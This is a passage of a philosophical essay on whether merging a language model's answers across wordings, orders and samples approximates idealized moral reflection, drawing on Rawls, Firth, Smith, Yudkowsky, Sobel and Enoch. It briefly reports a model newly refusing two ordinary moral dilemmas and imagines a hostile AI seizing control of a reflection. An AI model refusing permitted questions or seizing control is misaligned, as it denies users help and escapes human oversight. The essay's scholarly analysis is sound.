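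People can sometimes stop the regress without agreeing on exact weights. With labels and a temperature of 0.3, equal weights give the timesheet case a score of 0.60 and usage weights give 0.48. If everyone agrees to give each score between 40 and 60 percent of the weight, the combined score lies between 0.53 and 0.55, and the verdict is "report". But they still have to agree on that range, and someone who thinks only usage matters has no reason to accept it.

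### Measurement and convention

Defenders of merged verdicts can point out that every measurement rests on conventions, and that a room has a definite temperature whether we measure it in Celsius or Fahrenheit. But the choice between equal weights and usage weights can change the verdict itself, whereas the warmer of two rooms is the same on either scale.

Inflation is a closer comparison. A price index depends on which goods statisticians include and how they weight them, so two sensible indexes can differ on whether prices rose. People still find such indexes useful because a purpose guides the choice of weights. For example, a cost-of-living index for pensioners should reflect what pensioners buy.

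A purpose can also settle how to merge answers into one verdict. If a company wants to know what its chatbot tells most nurses, the product determines the settings, and its users determine how much weight each form of the question gets. The question then has a definite answer, but that answer is a fact about the product and its users. People are most likely to ask, "What does this model think the nurse should do?" That question has no comparable purpose to determine the settings and weights, so the comparison with inflation helps least there.

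Another reply is that the choice of convention does no harm where the results agree. This is right about the morphine case, and agreement across different methods is some evidence that the result is not an artifact of one of them. In Huang's experiment, for example, ratings, free text and balanced yes-or-no answers ordered the dilemmas in much the same way. But the reply doesn't help with the timesheet case, and it assumes that the researcher tried specifications different enough to have disagreed. Sixteen specifications that all used the word "falsified" might agree only because they shared that word.

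### Keeping only the verdicts that survive

A stricter approach is to report a verdict only if every reasonable specification gives it. Philosophers have a similar theory of vague words, called supervaluationism. "Bald" has no exact boundary, but there are many acceptable ways to draw one. On this view, "he is bald" is true if it holds under every acceptable boundary, false if it holds under none, and neither true nor false otherwise.

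By this standard, "report" is the model's verdict on the morphine, and the model has no verdict on the timesheet. Supervaluationism has the odd consequence that a borderline man is definitely "either bald or not bald", since every boundary puts him on one side or the other, yet he is neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald. Likewise, every specification gives exactly one verdict on the timesheet, but no verdict holds under all of them.

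This approach avoids the regress because unanimity requires no weights, only a list of reasonable specifications. But whoever draws up that list has a lot of power over the verdict. A hospital that wanted no advice about timesheets could remove the verdict by adding one loaded wording. A hospital that wanted "report" could get it by excluding the usage weights and the yes-or-no format, because all four remaining specifications would agree. "Reasonable" is also vague, so people can disagree about which lists are reasonable, much as they disagreed about weights.

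Some exclusions are easy to defend. A specification that always lists "report" first, or drops all hesitant replies, has a known fault. It is harder to decide whether to exclude free-form advice. A model without instructions may not be trying to give a verdict, but people normally ask for advice that way. The choice matters a great deal in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's data. On the 100 unedited stories in their sample, about 65 percent of verdicts were the same under all three procedures that included a request for a verdict. In the full sample, the share was 35.7 percent when one of the three procedures was free-form.

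Requiring unanimity can therefore leave a third to two thirds of cases without a verdict, at least for those older models and a sample with more unstable cases than usual. Both figures come from single runs, so chance makes the loss look larger than it would if each procedure's verdict came from a vote over repeated runs. The loss also tends to grow as researchers test more specifications. If each specification independently had a 2 percent chance of departing from the usual verdict, 72 percent of cases would still have a verdict after 16 specifications, and almost none would after 384. Real specifications share a model and usually much of their wording, so they often depart from the usual verdict on the same cases, and the loss should be smaller.

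Requiring agreement from 90 percent of specifications would keep more verdicts, but the percentage in agreement depends on how many near-copies the list contains, so the problem of how to weight the specifications would return.

### Showing the alternatives or choosing in advance

Social scientists face the same problem when a result depends on how they analyze their data. In 2018, Silberzahn and colleagues reported a study in which 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect, and nine did not.

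In a multiverse analysis, researchers run every combination of reasonable choices and publish all the results. A specification curve plots these results from lowest to highest and marks below each one the choices that produced it. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) uses such curves to show 960 combinations of decisions for one earlier study in computational social science.

For the timesheet, this kind of analysis is more informative than either verdict. Equal weights give "report" in seven of eight specifications, while usage weights give it in two of eight. Temperature has a smaller effect, with "report" winning in six of eight specifications at 0.7 and three of eight at 0.3. Changing the answer format or the combination rule changes the count by only one. The verdict therefore depends mainly on how much weight the sympathetic wording gets, and readers can consider whether that wording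 describes the case fairly.

A multiverse includes only the choices that researchers thought of and were able to test. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), an evaluation of AI safety, lists 29 planned dimensions of choice. Even two options for each would give more than 500 million combinations. Its main curve has 18 specifications and an exploratory one has 384, and the paper states that they cover only part of the planned space. The share of a curve that favors "report" also depends on which alternatives the researchers included, so it is not the probability that "report" is right.

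Researchers can instead preregister the specification, which means fixing and publishing it before they see any answers. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell recommend this for studies of models' cultural values. Without preregistration, a researcher who preferred "do not report" could try all 16 specifications and publish one of the seven that gave that verdict. Preregistration also makes later changes visible. In the study of investment decisions described below, the researcher froze an analysis plan before the last round of data collection and later reported three departures from it.

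Preregistration prevents people from choosing a specification because of the result it gives, but it doesn't make the choice less arbitrary. Two honest researchers could register different specifications for the timesheet and get opposite verdicts. Yorke recommends combining the two methods by choosing a small set of plausible alternatives in advance, running each more than once, and reporting how many individual outcomes change.

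### When the model changes under the same name

Even a complete, preregistered specification can stop giving the same verdict. Most people use leading models through a company's servers, and the company can change which model the name in the specification refers to.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) distinguishes two ways this can happen. In version drift, the model stays the same but the company changes how it runs, for example by adding safety filters or changing default settings. In product drift, the company replaces or withdraws the model. Facchini asked several models whether to invest in a startup, varying only the founder's name and university. Of the four models tested in September 2025, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available a year later under the same name and by the same route.

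GPT-4.1's pattern of bias changed between runs, even though the prompts were exactly the same and the model's name included a date, which is supposed to identify a fixed version. Its preference for graduates of elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and an apparent preference for French names over White American ones, initially 0.30, disappeared. The evidence is stronger for a change in the overall pattern than for any single change, since none of the individual changes passed the strictest statistical test. Another run of the same model five weeks later showed no detectable difference.

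Huang found a similar change in Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers to moral dilemmas between June and August 2026. With thinking off, the effect of option order fell by roughly half, from −0.176 to −0.091. The difference between its answers to opposite questions stayed at −0.273. At the low reasoning setting, the model reasoned before answering in 59 percent of June's runs but in none of August's. It also began refusing to answer two dilemmas about a vet. Huang could not identify the cause. Anthropic states that it doesn't update the weights or configuration behind an existing model name, though it may change the surrounding software.

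Drift can affect some specifications more than others. If only the effect of order changes, a verdict based on a single order could reverse, while an average over both orders would stay the same. Drift is also more likely to reverse the verdict in a close case than in a clear one. A drop of 0.02 would reverse the timesheet verdict that is based on an average of 0.51, but none of the morphine verdicts.

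Some model names are designed to point to different versions over time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under a name that OpenAI can redirect to updated versions. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed. Facchini also found that companies promised between zero and six months' notice before changing or retiring a model, which is too short to protect a specification that has to last a year.

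Recording the date of every call lets researchers report "this model's verdict in September" rather than "this model's verdict". Huang also recommends repeating some of the old questions before combining data from different times. When identical prompts were sent two to four weeks apart, one Claude model gave the same answer 97.5 percent of the time and another 98.8 percent, which gives a rough idea of what little or no drift looks like. GPT-5.6-Luna, with reasoning off, gave the same answer only 85.6 percent of the time after three to fourteen days, so the test would need a different baseline for each model. Repeating questions can show that a model has changed, but it can't recover the earlier version. Researchers can keep a version if they download the model's weights and run it themselves, but they can't do this with Claude or GPT-6.

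## Could the aggregate stand in for idealized reflection?

If a researcher downloads a model's weights, fixes every item in the specification and publishes the list, other people can reproduce the model's verdict on the timesheet. The nurse may still ask why that verdict deserves any trust. One possible reason is that it comes close to the conclusion of idealized reflection. Philosophers disagree about what such reflection requires.

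### Four accounts of the standard

The philosopher John Rawls proposed in a 1951 article that ethics should start from the "considered judgments" of competent judges. A competent judge has ordinary intelligence and knowledge, looks for reasons on both sides, and understands the interests at stake. To make a considered judgment, the judge must have nothing to gain or fear from the verdict, study the facts, give all sides a fair hearing, and feel certain. The judgment must also be stable, meaning that competent judges at other times and places reach the same one in similar cases.

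In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls described how we look for general principles that would explain these judgments. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, we revise one or the other, and we repeat this until they fit. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium. The nurse might feel sure that nobody should lose a job over one afternoon with a sick child, and equally sure that staff records must be honest. After reflection, the nurse might adopt a principle that excuses a single small lapse and then test it on other cases, or might give up one of the two judgments.

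In a 1952 article, Roderick Firth explained moral claims by the reactions of an imagined "ideal observer". This observer knows every non-moral fact, can imagine all of them vividly at once, has no personal interest in the case, feels no passion towards the people in it, and always reacts to the same act in the same way. The observer is otherwise a normal person. Roughly, reporting the colleague is right if every such observer would approve of it.

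Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) uses an advisor instead of an observer. On this view, you have reason to do what a fully rational version of you would want you to do in your actual circumstances. The advisor has all the relevant true beliefs, no false ones, and desires that fit together. The advisor may want you to do something different from what the advisor would do in your place. A fully rational nurse might talk to the colleague tonight, but if the actual nurse is exhausted and furious, the advisor might want the nurse to go home and sleep first. Smith also argues that there are moral reasons only if all fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in a given situation. Convergence was still a topic in a 2024 issue of *Belgrade Philosophical Annual*, titled *The Moral Problem*, that looks back on 30 years of discussion.

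*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes a standard for a future superintelligent AI to act on. It distinguishes a person's decision from their "volition". For example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds the diamond he wants, but the diamond is in box B, so in a sense he wants box B. Humanity's extrapolated volition is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together".

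The essay also has terms for extrapolations that go badly. "Spread" means the result is unpredictable, as when someone has a 30 percent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. "Muddle" means the result contradicts itself, as when someone would reject the banana if they got it and complain if they did not. "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. If spread and muddle are too high, the AI leaves the problem open and calls a programmer, or it suspends itself or shuts down.

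### The argument for substitution

The case for using a merged verdict in place of idealized reflection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Idealization removes distortions from a judgment.
2. Chance, option order and irrelevant wording distort a model's answers.
3. Aggregation removes these distortions.
4. So the aggregate approximates the idealized judgment.

The argument has some basis in accounts of idealized reflection. Rawls's 1951 article requires stable judgments, and Firth's observer never reacts differently to the same act. Voting over many reasoning chains and averaging over different orders of the answer options both make a model's verdicts more stable.

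But the conclusion does not follow from the premises, and a simple equation shows what is missing. Suppose the model rates reporting on a scale from −1 (clearly wrong) to 1 (clearly right), and let $s^*$ be the rating that idealized reflection would give. The model's rating in one run of question form $f$ is

$$x=s^*+B+u_f+e$$

Here $e$ is the effect of chance in that run, $u_f$ is the effect of the question form, and $B$ is the gap that remains after averaging over all forms and runs. If a researcher draws $N$ forms at random and runs each once, the expected squared distance between the average and $s^*$ is

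$$B^2+\frac{V_{\text{form}}+V_{\text{repeat}}}{N}$$

Suppose $B$ is 0.3 and the two variances are 0.04 and 0.09. The typical error is 0.47 for a single answer, 0.31 for an average over 24 forms, and 0.30 for an average over 1,000. Further averaging would barely reduce the error, and most of the original error remains. If reflection would lead to a rating of −0.2 for reporting, the average would be near 0.1, which is the opposite verdict.

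The argument must therefore also assume that $B$ is small. The term $B$ includes any bias that all chains share and anything else that separates the model's judgment from a reflective one. Its size also depends on the form weights, because the effects $u_f$ average to zero only under the weights the researcher has chosen. Giving the sympathetic wording more weight therefore changes $B$ even though the model stays the same.

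The first premise is true but incomplete, because idealization also adds things to a judgment. The table lists some features the four accounts require.

| Feature of idealized judgment | Who requires it | Does merging answers provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| The same reaction to the same case | Rawls, Firth | Yes, except near a tie |
| No effect from option order | All four, by implication | Yes, with equal weight on every order |
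| No personal stake in the verdict | Rawls, Firth | Merging makes no difference |
| All the relevant facts | Firth, Smith, Yudkowsky | No |
| Principles, judgments or desires revised until they fit | Rawls, Smith | No |
| Learning from other people | Yudkowsky | No |

The second premise is strongest for option order, since nobody thinks the order of a list affects what the nurse should do. For wording, it holds only if the wording is irrelevant, which is itself a moral question. It is least clear for chance, because calling a random draw a distortion assumes that the model has an underlying view from which the draw departs. The model may have only a tendency to answer "report" 60 percent of the time, in which case a chain of reasoning that ends in "do not report" is as much a part of that tendency as any other.

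The third premise holds for option order when the orders are weighted equally. It holds for chance when there are enough chains, and for wording only relative to the chosen weights.

### Facts that a vote leaves out

Merging answers adds no facts about the case. The right verdict might depend on whether the hospital warns staff before dismissing them. If the prompt doesn't include that fact, sampling a thousand reasoning chains will only produce guesses about it.

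A large sample can still contain more relevant points than any single chain, but a vote on verdicts makes poor use of them. Suppose the description mentions in passing that the colleague has already told the payroll office and paid the money back. Thirty percent of chains mention this and end in "do not report", while the rest omit it and end in "report". More than 99.9 percent of 25-chain samples will include at least one chain that mentions the repayment, yet the majority verdict will be "report" in 98 percent of samples. Someone who read all 25 chains would see that most of them had left out a relevant fact, and would probably side with the minority.

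Reflection requires comparing cases, because in reflective equilibrium a reason that comes up in one case can force a change in another. Yudkowsky rejects extrapolating the person you would become if you made your decisions alone in a padded cell, because people predictably influence each other. Reasoning chains sampled separately from one prompt have no such influence on each other. The jury theorem assumes this independence, but the same independence prevents a reason found in one chain from changing the answer in another.

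A defender of merging can reply that a model could read all the chains and reconcile them. Such a model might well detect the repayment, but the order in which it reads the chains could affect its verdict. Chen and colleagues found that order had little effect on problems with known answers, but position seems to matter most when nothing else favors one option.

The researcher could also average over a random sample of reading orders. This would produce separate verdicts from readers that had not considered one another's reasons. Another model could read those verdicts, but the researcher would then have to decide when to stop adding readers.

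### When a close split is the finding

Suppose 55 percent of a very large sample of chains end in "report". This could happen in at least three situations. Reporting could be right, with many chains containing mistakes. The reasons could be almost evenly balanced, so that an ideal judge would accept either choice. Or well-informed people could remain split 55 to 45 after reflection, and the model might have learned to reproduce their disagreement.

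The vote returns "report" in all three situations, and adding more chains only makes that result more certain. In the second situation, that answer is misleading because both choices are acceptable.

Rawls would not have treated a narrow lead as a considered judgment. In *A Theory of Justice*, he sets aside judgments that people make hesitantly or with little confidence, and he hopes that principles drawn from firmer judgments will guide us in doubtful cases. For the nurse, this would mean starting with cases such as the stolen morphine, working out why reporting is right there, and asking whether the same reasons apply to the timesheet. Sampling more answers about the timesheet does not involve any of these steps.

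Yudkowsky also writes that coherence is "not a simple question of a majority vote". A strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one shared by 60 percent. The essay also requires more agreement to steer people towards a specific outcome than to prevent one. These rules concern people's extrapolated wishes, not a model's reasoning chains, but the same caution would make a 55 percent majority a weak reason for an irreversible report.

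Publishing the share along with the verdict partly answers this objection, because readers would know the answers were split. But a share of 0.55 would look the same in all three situations. Telling them apart would require reading the chains for mistakes or knowing what informed people think.

### Verdicts that do not fit together

Reflective equilibrium produces a set of judgments and principles that fit each other, so a stand-in for it has to do well on many questions at once. If merged verdicts matched the idealized ones 90 percent of the time, independently for each question, the chance of a match on all of 20 related questions would be about 12 percent.

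The mistakes may also leave the set of merged answers inconsistent. For example, these might be that the nurse should not report the timesheet, that the nurse should report a colleague who took a box of gloves worth less than the false hours, and that only the size of the loss matters. A majority of chains could support each answer even if no single chain accepted all three, as in the discursive dilemma. A reflective person who noticed the conflict would have to give up at least one of these judgments. A program could instead find the consistent set that requires the fewest changes, but the number of changes is a poor guide to which judgment has the weakest reasons.

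Matthieu Queloz questions how much coherence can help. His 2025 paper *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* starts from a common reason for optimism about language models. Truths about the world are consistent with one another, and many follow from or support others. A model could use these connections to fill gaps and correct errors in its training data. If it has learned that Lyon is north of Marseille and Paris is north of Lyon, it can reject a text that puts Paris south of Marseille.

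Queloz argues that moral truth may be much less systematic. Some philosophers hold that values such as loyalty and honesty can conflict without any common principle to rank them. On that view, knowing how much loyalty matters in the timesheet case tells us little about how much it matters elsewhere, and a set of verdicts could be systematic because it leaves out something of value. Queloz concludes that the less systematic moral truth is, the less models have to guide them and the more people must deliberate for themselves.

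If Queloz is right, merged verdicts that don't fit together are weaker evidence of error, but making them fit is also less likely to improve them. The argument affects human reflection too, since Rawls's method relies on fit between judgments and principles. But it does not justify opposite verdicts from a model on the same case when someone reverses the options. Even if every case needs its own weighing of values, changing the order of the options in the nurse's case does not make it a different case.

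I would expect most defenders of coherence to answer that similar cases must still have similar verdicts.

 That is hard to deny, but people who disagree about the nurse often disagree about which similarities matter.

### Whose reflection it would be

A merged verdict comes from a model that a company trained, while the nurse presumably wants to know what the nurse, or people in general, would conclude. Even an idealized version of the same person may be too different to have authority over them. Norlin (1995), reviewing an article by the philosopher Connie Rosati, explains her argument that what is good for someone must connect with what that person cares about. A fully informed version of a person would need empathy to understand how other people feel. If the actual person lacks empathy, they may not care what that version wants, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order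 chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would.

Norlin replies that whether ordinary people would care about their advisor's wishes is an empirical question. He adds that Rosati's arguments apply only to advisors who know everything about the options, and that she might accept an advisor who knows as much as the person can know. Neither reply helps much when the advisor is a language model, because its verdict may have no connection to what this nurse cares about.

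The best answer to the objection is that a model might predict human reflection without undergoing it. A friend who knows the nurse well can often tell what the nurse will decide after a night's sleep, even if the friend would decide differently. Similarly, a researcher could ask the model, "What would most nurses conclude after reading the hospital's policy and discussing the case for a weekend?" instead of asking, "What should the nurse do?"

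Researchers could test this with deliberative polls, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed. In these polls, a random sample of people answer questions before and after a period of briefing and discussion. Researchers could ask a model to predict the second set of answers, using polls whose results it had not seen in training. They could then measure how often the model was right, and whether averaging its predictions across different forms of each question made them more accurate. The jury theorem's premise about competence would have a clear meaning here, because the poll results would determine which predictions were correct.

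A good record on such polls would support only short extrapolations. A weekend of discussion is much less than full information and unlimited time, and nobody has data on what people conclude after a century of thought. Yudkowsky warns that someone trying to help a friend should not extrapolate the friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. A model trained to continue text might also predict how people write about careful reflection, which may differ from where such reflection would lead them.

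### Stability as a necessary test

Stable verdicts can be wrong, but instability can still reveal errors. If the idealized verdict doesn't depend on option order, a model that changes its verdict when the options are reversed must disagree with the idealized verdict in at least one order.

Verdicts that change when a question is reworded give a minimum error rate without an answer key. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, reversing the order of the options changed 14.3 percent of one model's verdicts on ambiguous scenarios, before the model had extra training. At least one verdict in each changed pair must differ from the idealized verdict, so at least 7 percent of all verdicts across the two orders must differ from it. The rate is higher if an ideal judge would find some of the scenarios with changed verdicts evenly balanced, because both verdicts in those pairs would be misleading.

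Stability does not limit how often a model can be wrong. A model that answers "report" to every question about misconduct passes a stability test perfectly and could be wrong in most cases.

The test also works only on the answers before they are averaged, since an average over both orders is stable however much the order affects the model's answers. A developer who wants to use stability as evidence has to publish how the separate answers varied.

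### Which idealization, and why

The discussion so far has treated idealized reflection as a fixed standard that the aggregate might not meet. Critics argue that this standard has its own problems, and some of them closely resemble the problems with merged verdicts.

*Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel, 1994) argues that it is unworkable to define what is good for a person by what they would prefer if fully informed. To compare life as a nurse with life as a musician, the informed self has to know what each is like for the person living it. The paper is about well-being, but the same difficulty applies to judgments of right and wrong.

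*Against utilitarianism*, the online writer Gwern's outline of the paper, describes two ways the informed self might learn this. A "serial" self lives one life after another and remembers them, so its knowledge of earlier lives would change how it lives later ones. An "amnesia" self forgets each life before it starts the next, so its judgments at different times may contradict each other.

Each sampled chain is much like the amnesia self because it begins with no memory of the others. A model that reads the chains one after another is closer to the serial self, since what it has already read can affect how it interprets the next one. One possible reply in the outline is that an unspecified algorithm could weigh the amnesia self's judgments and produce a final one, in which case the ideal advisor would also need a combination rule.

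Rosati makes a related argument, which Norlin summarizes. Someone choosing between a life of sympathy for others and a life of "resolute obtuseness" is choosing which sensibilities to develop. An advisor who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that it had no personality of its own, and so no basis for preferring either. Norlin objects that Rosati shows only that such an advisor is hard to imagine, not that it is impossible.

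Other replies require less of the ideal advisor. Gwern rejects the requirement that the advisor never make a mistake, because nearly every moral theory would fail it. The outline also describes Stephen Campbell's 2006 thesis, which proposes comparing lives in pairs and using points to settle ties and cycles. These replies may well save the ideal advisor from incoherence, but they also make its verdict depend on how much error to allow and how to award the points. This weakens the case for treating it as the one correct standard.

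The philosopher David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone should idealize at all. In a passage that *Against utilitarianism* quotes, he compares a judgment to a watch. We keep the battery charged because the watch is supposed to track a time that does not depend on it. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a weak battery could not make the watch wrong, and we would lose this reason to charge it. Enoch is arguing against the view that idealized responses make moral claims true instead of tracking a truth that is already there.

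The same dilemma applies to merging a model's answers. If there is an independent right answer about the nurse, removing noise makes sense, but the model also has to be competent. If the right answer is instead whatever the merged verdict is, the noise has nothing to distort, and we need some other reason to prefer the merged verdict to a single chain.

Sobel later replied that someone who grounds value in a person's desires has a good reason to idealize, because a desire that rests on a false picture of an option is not really a desire for that option. Enoch answered in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* by pointing out that philosophers who build moral facts out of our responses rarely count all of our actual responses. Sobel's reason would justify discounting the chains that overlooked the repaid money, since they rested on a false picture of the case, but not outvoting a chain that had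 all the facts right and gave more weight to loyalty.

Even with the correct facts, there are still many ways to idealize the nurse. Vividly imagining the sick child might lead to "do not report", while calmly reviewing the hospital's accounts might lead to "report". Someone who first studies how small frauds grow may understand the colleague's story differently from someone who hears the story first, even if both learn the same things. Choosing among these ways of idealizing the nurse already involves a judgment about what matters.

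The nurse could choose the procedure, but may be torn about how to think as well as about what to do, and could choose badly. Letting an idealized nurse choose is circular, because we need a procedure to find out what the idealized nurse would choose. A procedure is also not justified just because the person who comes out of it would approve of it, because someone brainwashed into loving rules might be grateful for the brainwashing.

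Given these problems, defenders of merged verdicts have a partial reply: the aggregate is no worse than idealized reflection, since both depend on choices that the facts do not settle. But two arbitrary procedures can give different results, so this reply does not show that the aggregate is close to any particular idealization. Where nearly all plausible idealizations agree, as they presumably do that replacing patients' morphine with water is wrong, their shared verdict is a definite enough target. A model's separate answers are also likely to agree in such cases, so merging them adds little.

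### Letting reflections judge one another

One proposal is to consider the possible reflections together, since reflection could go in many directions. The reflections would vote on which of them are legitimate until their judgments settled. A reflection in which a hostile AI seized control partway through would presumably lose the support of the others, which could also recommend changes to prevent such a takeover.

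The proposal leaves the voting procedure open, but a simple version shows how it might work. Let $A_{ij}$ be the share of its approval that reflection $i$ gives to reflection $j$, so that each reflection's shares add up to 1. The legitimacy weights $w_j$ have settled when

$$w_j=\sum_i w_iA_{ij}$$

Approval then counts for more when it comes from a reflection that is itself legitimate. Google's original method for ranking web pages used a similar equation, with links in place of approval.

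Suppose reflection X ends in "report" and reflection Y ends in "do not report". X gives four points to itself and one to Y, which are shares of 0.8 and 0.2. Y gives three points to itself and two to X, which are shares of 0.6 and 0.4. The only weights that satisfy the equation are two thirds for X and one third for Y, so "report" wins. Nobody outside had to supply those weights, or weights on the weights, so the regress stops in this example.

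If X and Y each approve only of themselves, however, every pair of weights satisfies the equation, so the verdict is undetermined. We might expect this from people whose deepest values conflict.

Near-copies are a problem here too. If we add an exact copy of Y, and the copy receives as many points from every reflection as the original does, X's weight falls from two thirds to three sevenths and the verdict changes to "do not report". Someone still has to decide which reflections belong on the list and when two of them count as one.

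The worst problem comes from a reflection that approves only of itself. Suppose a third reflection, Z, ends in fanaticism and gives itself all its approval, while X and Y each give it 1 percent of theirs. Under the equation, Z ends up with all the weight, because it receives approval from X and Y and gives them none. Banning self-approval would not be enough, since two fanatical reflections could approve only of each other. Google's method avoids this by giving every page a small amount of weight regardless of which pages link to it. Doing the same here would require someone to choose how much weight to add and how to distribute it, which is the choice the proposal was meant to avoid.

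A researcher could try this method on a model's chains by asking the model to rate each chain's reasoning in light of the others. The chains would no longer be entirely separate, and those that left out the repaid money might lose support. But all the ratings would come from the same model. If the model gives workplace rules too much weight, it will probably give high ratings to chains that do the same.
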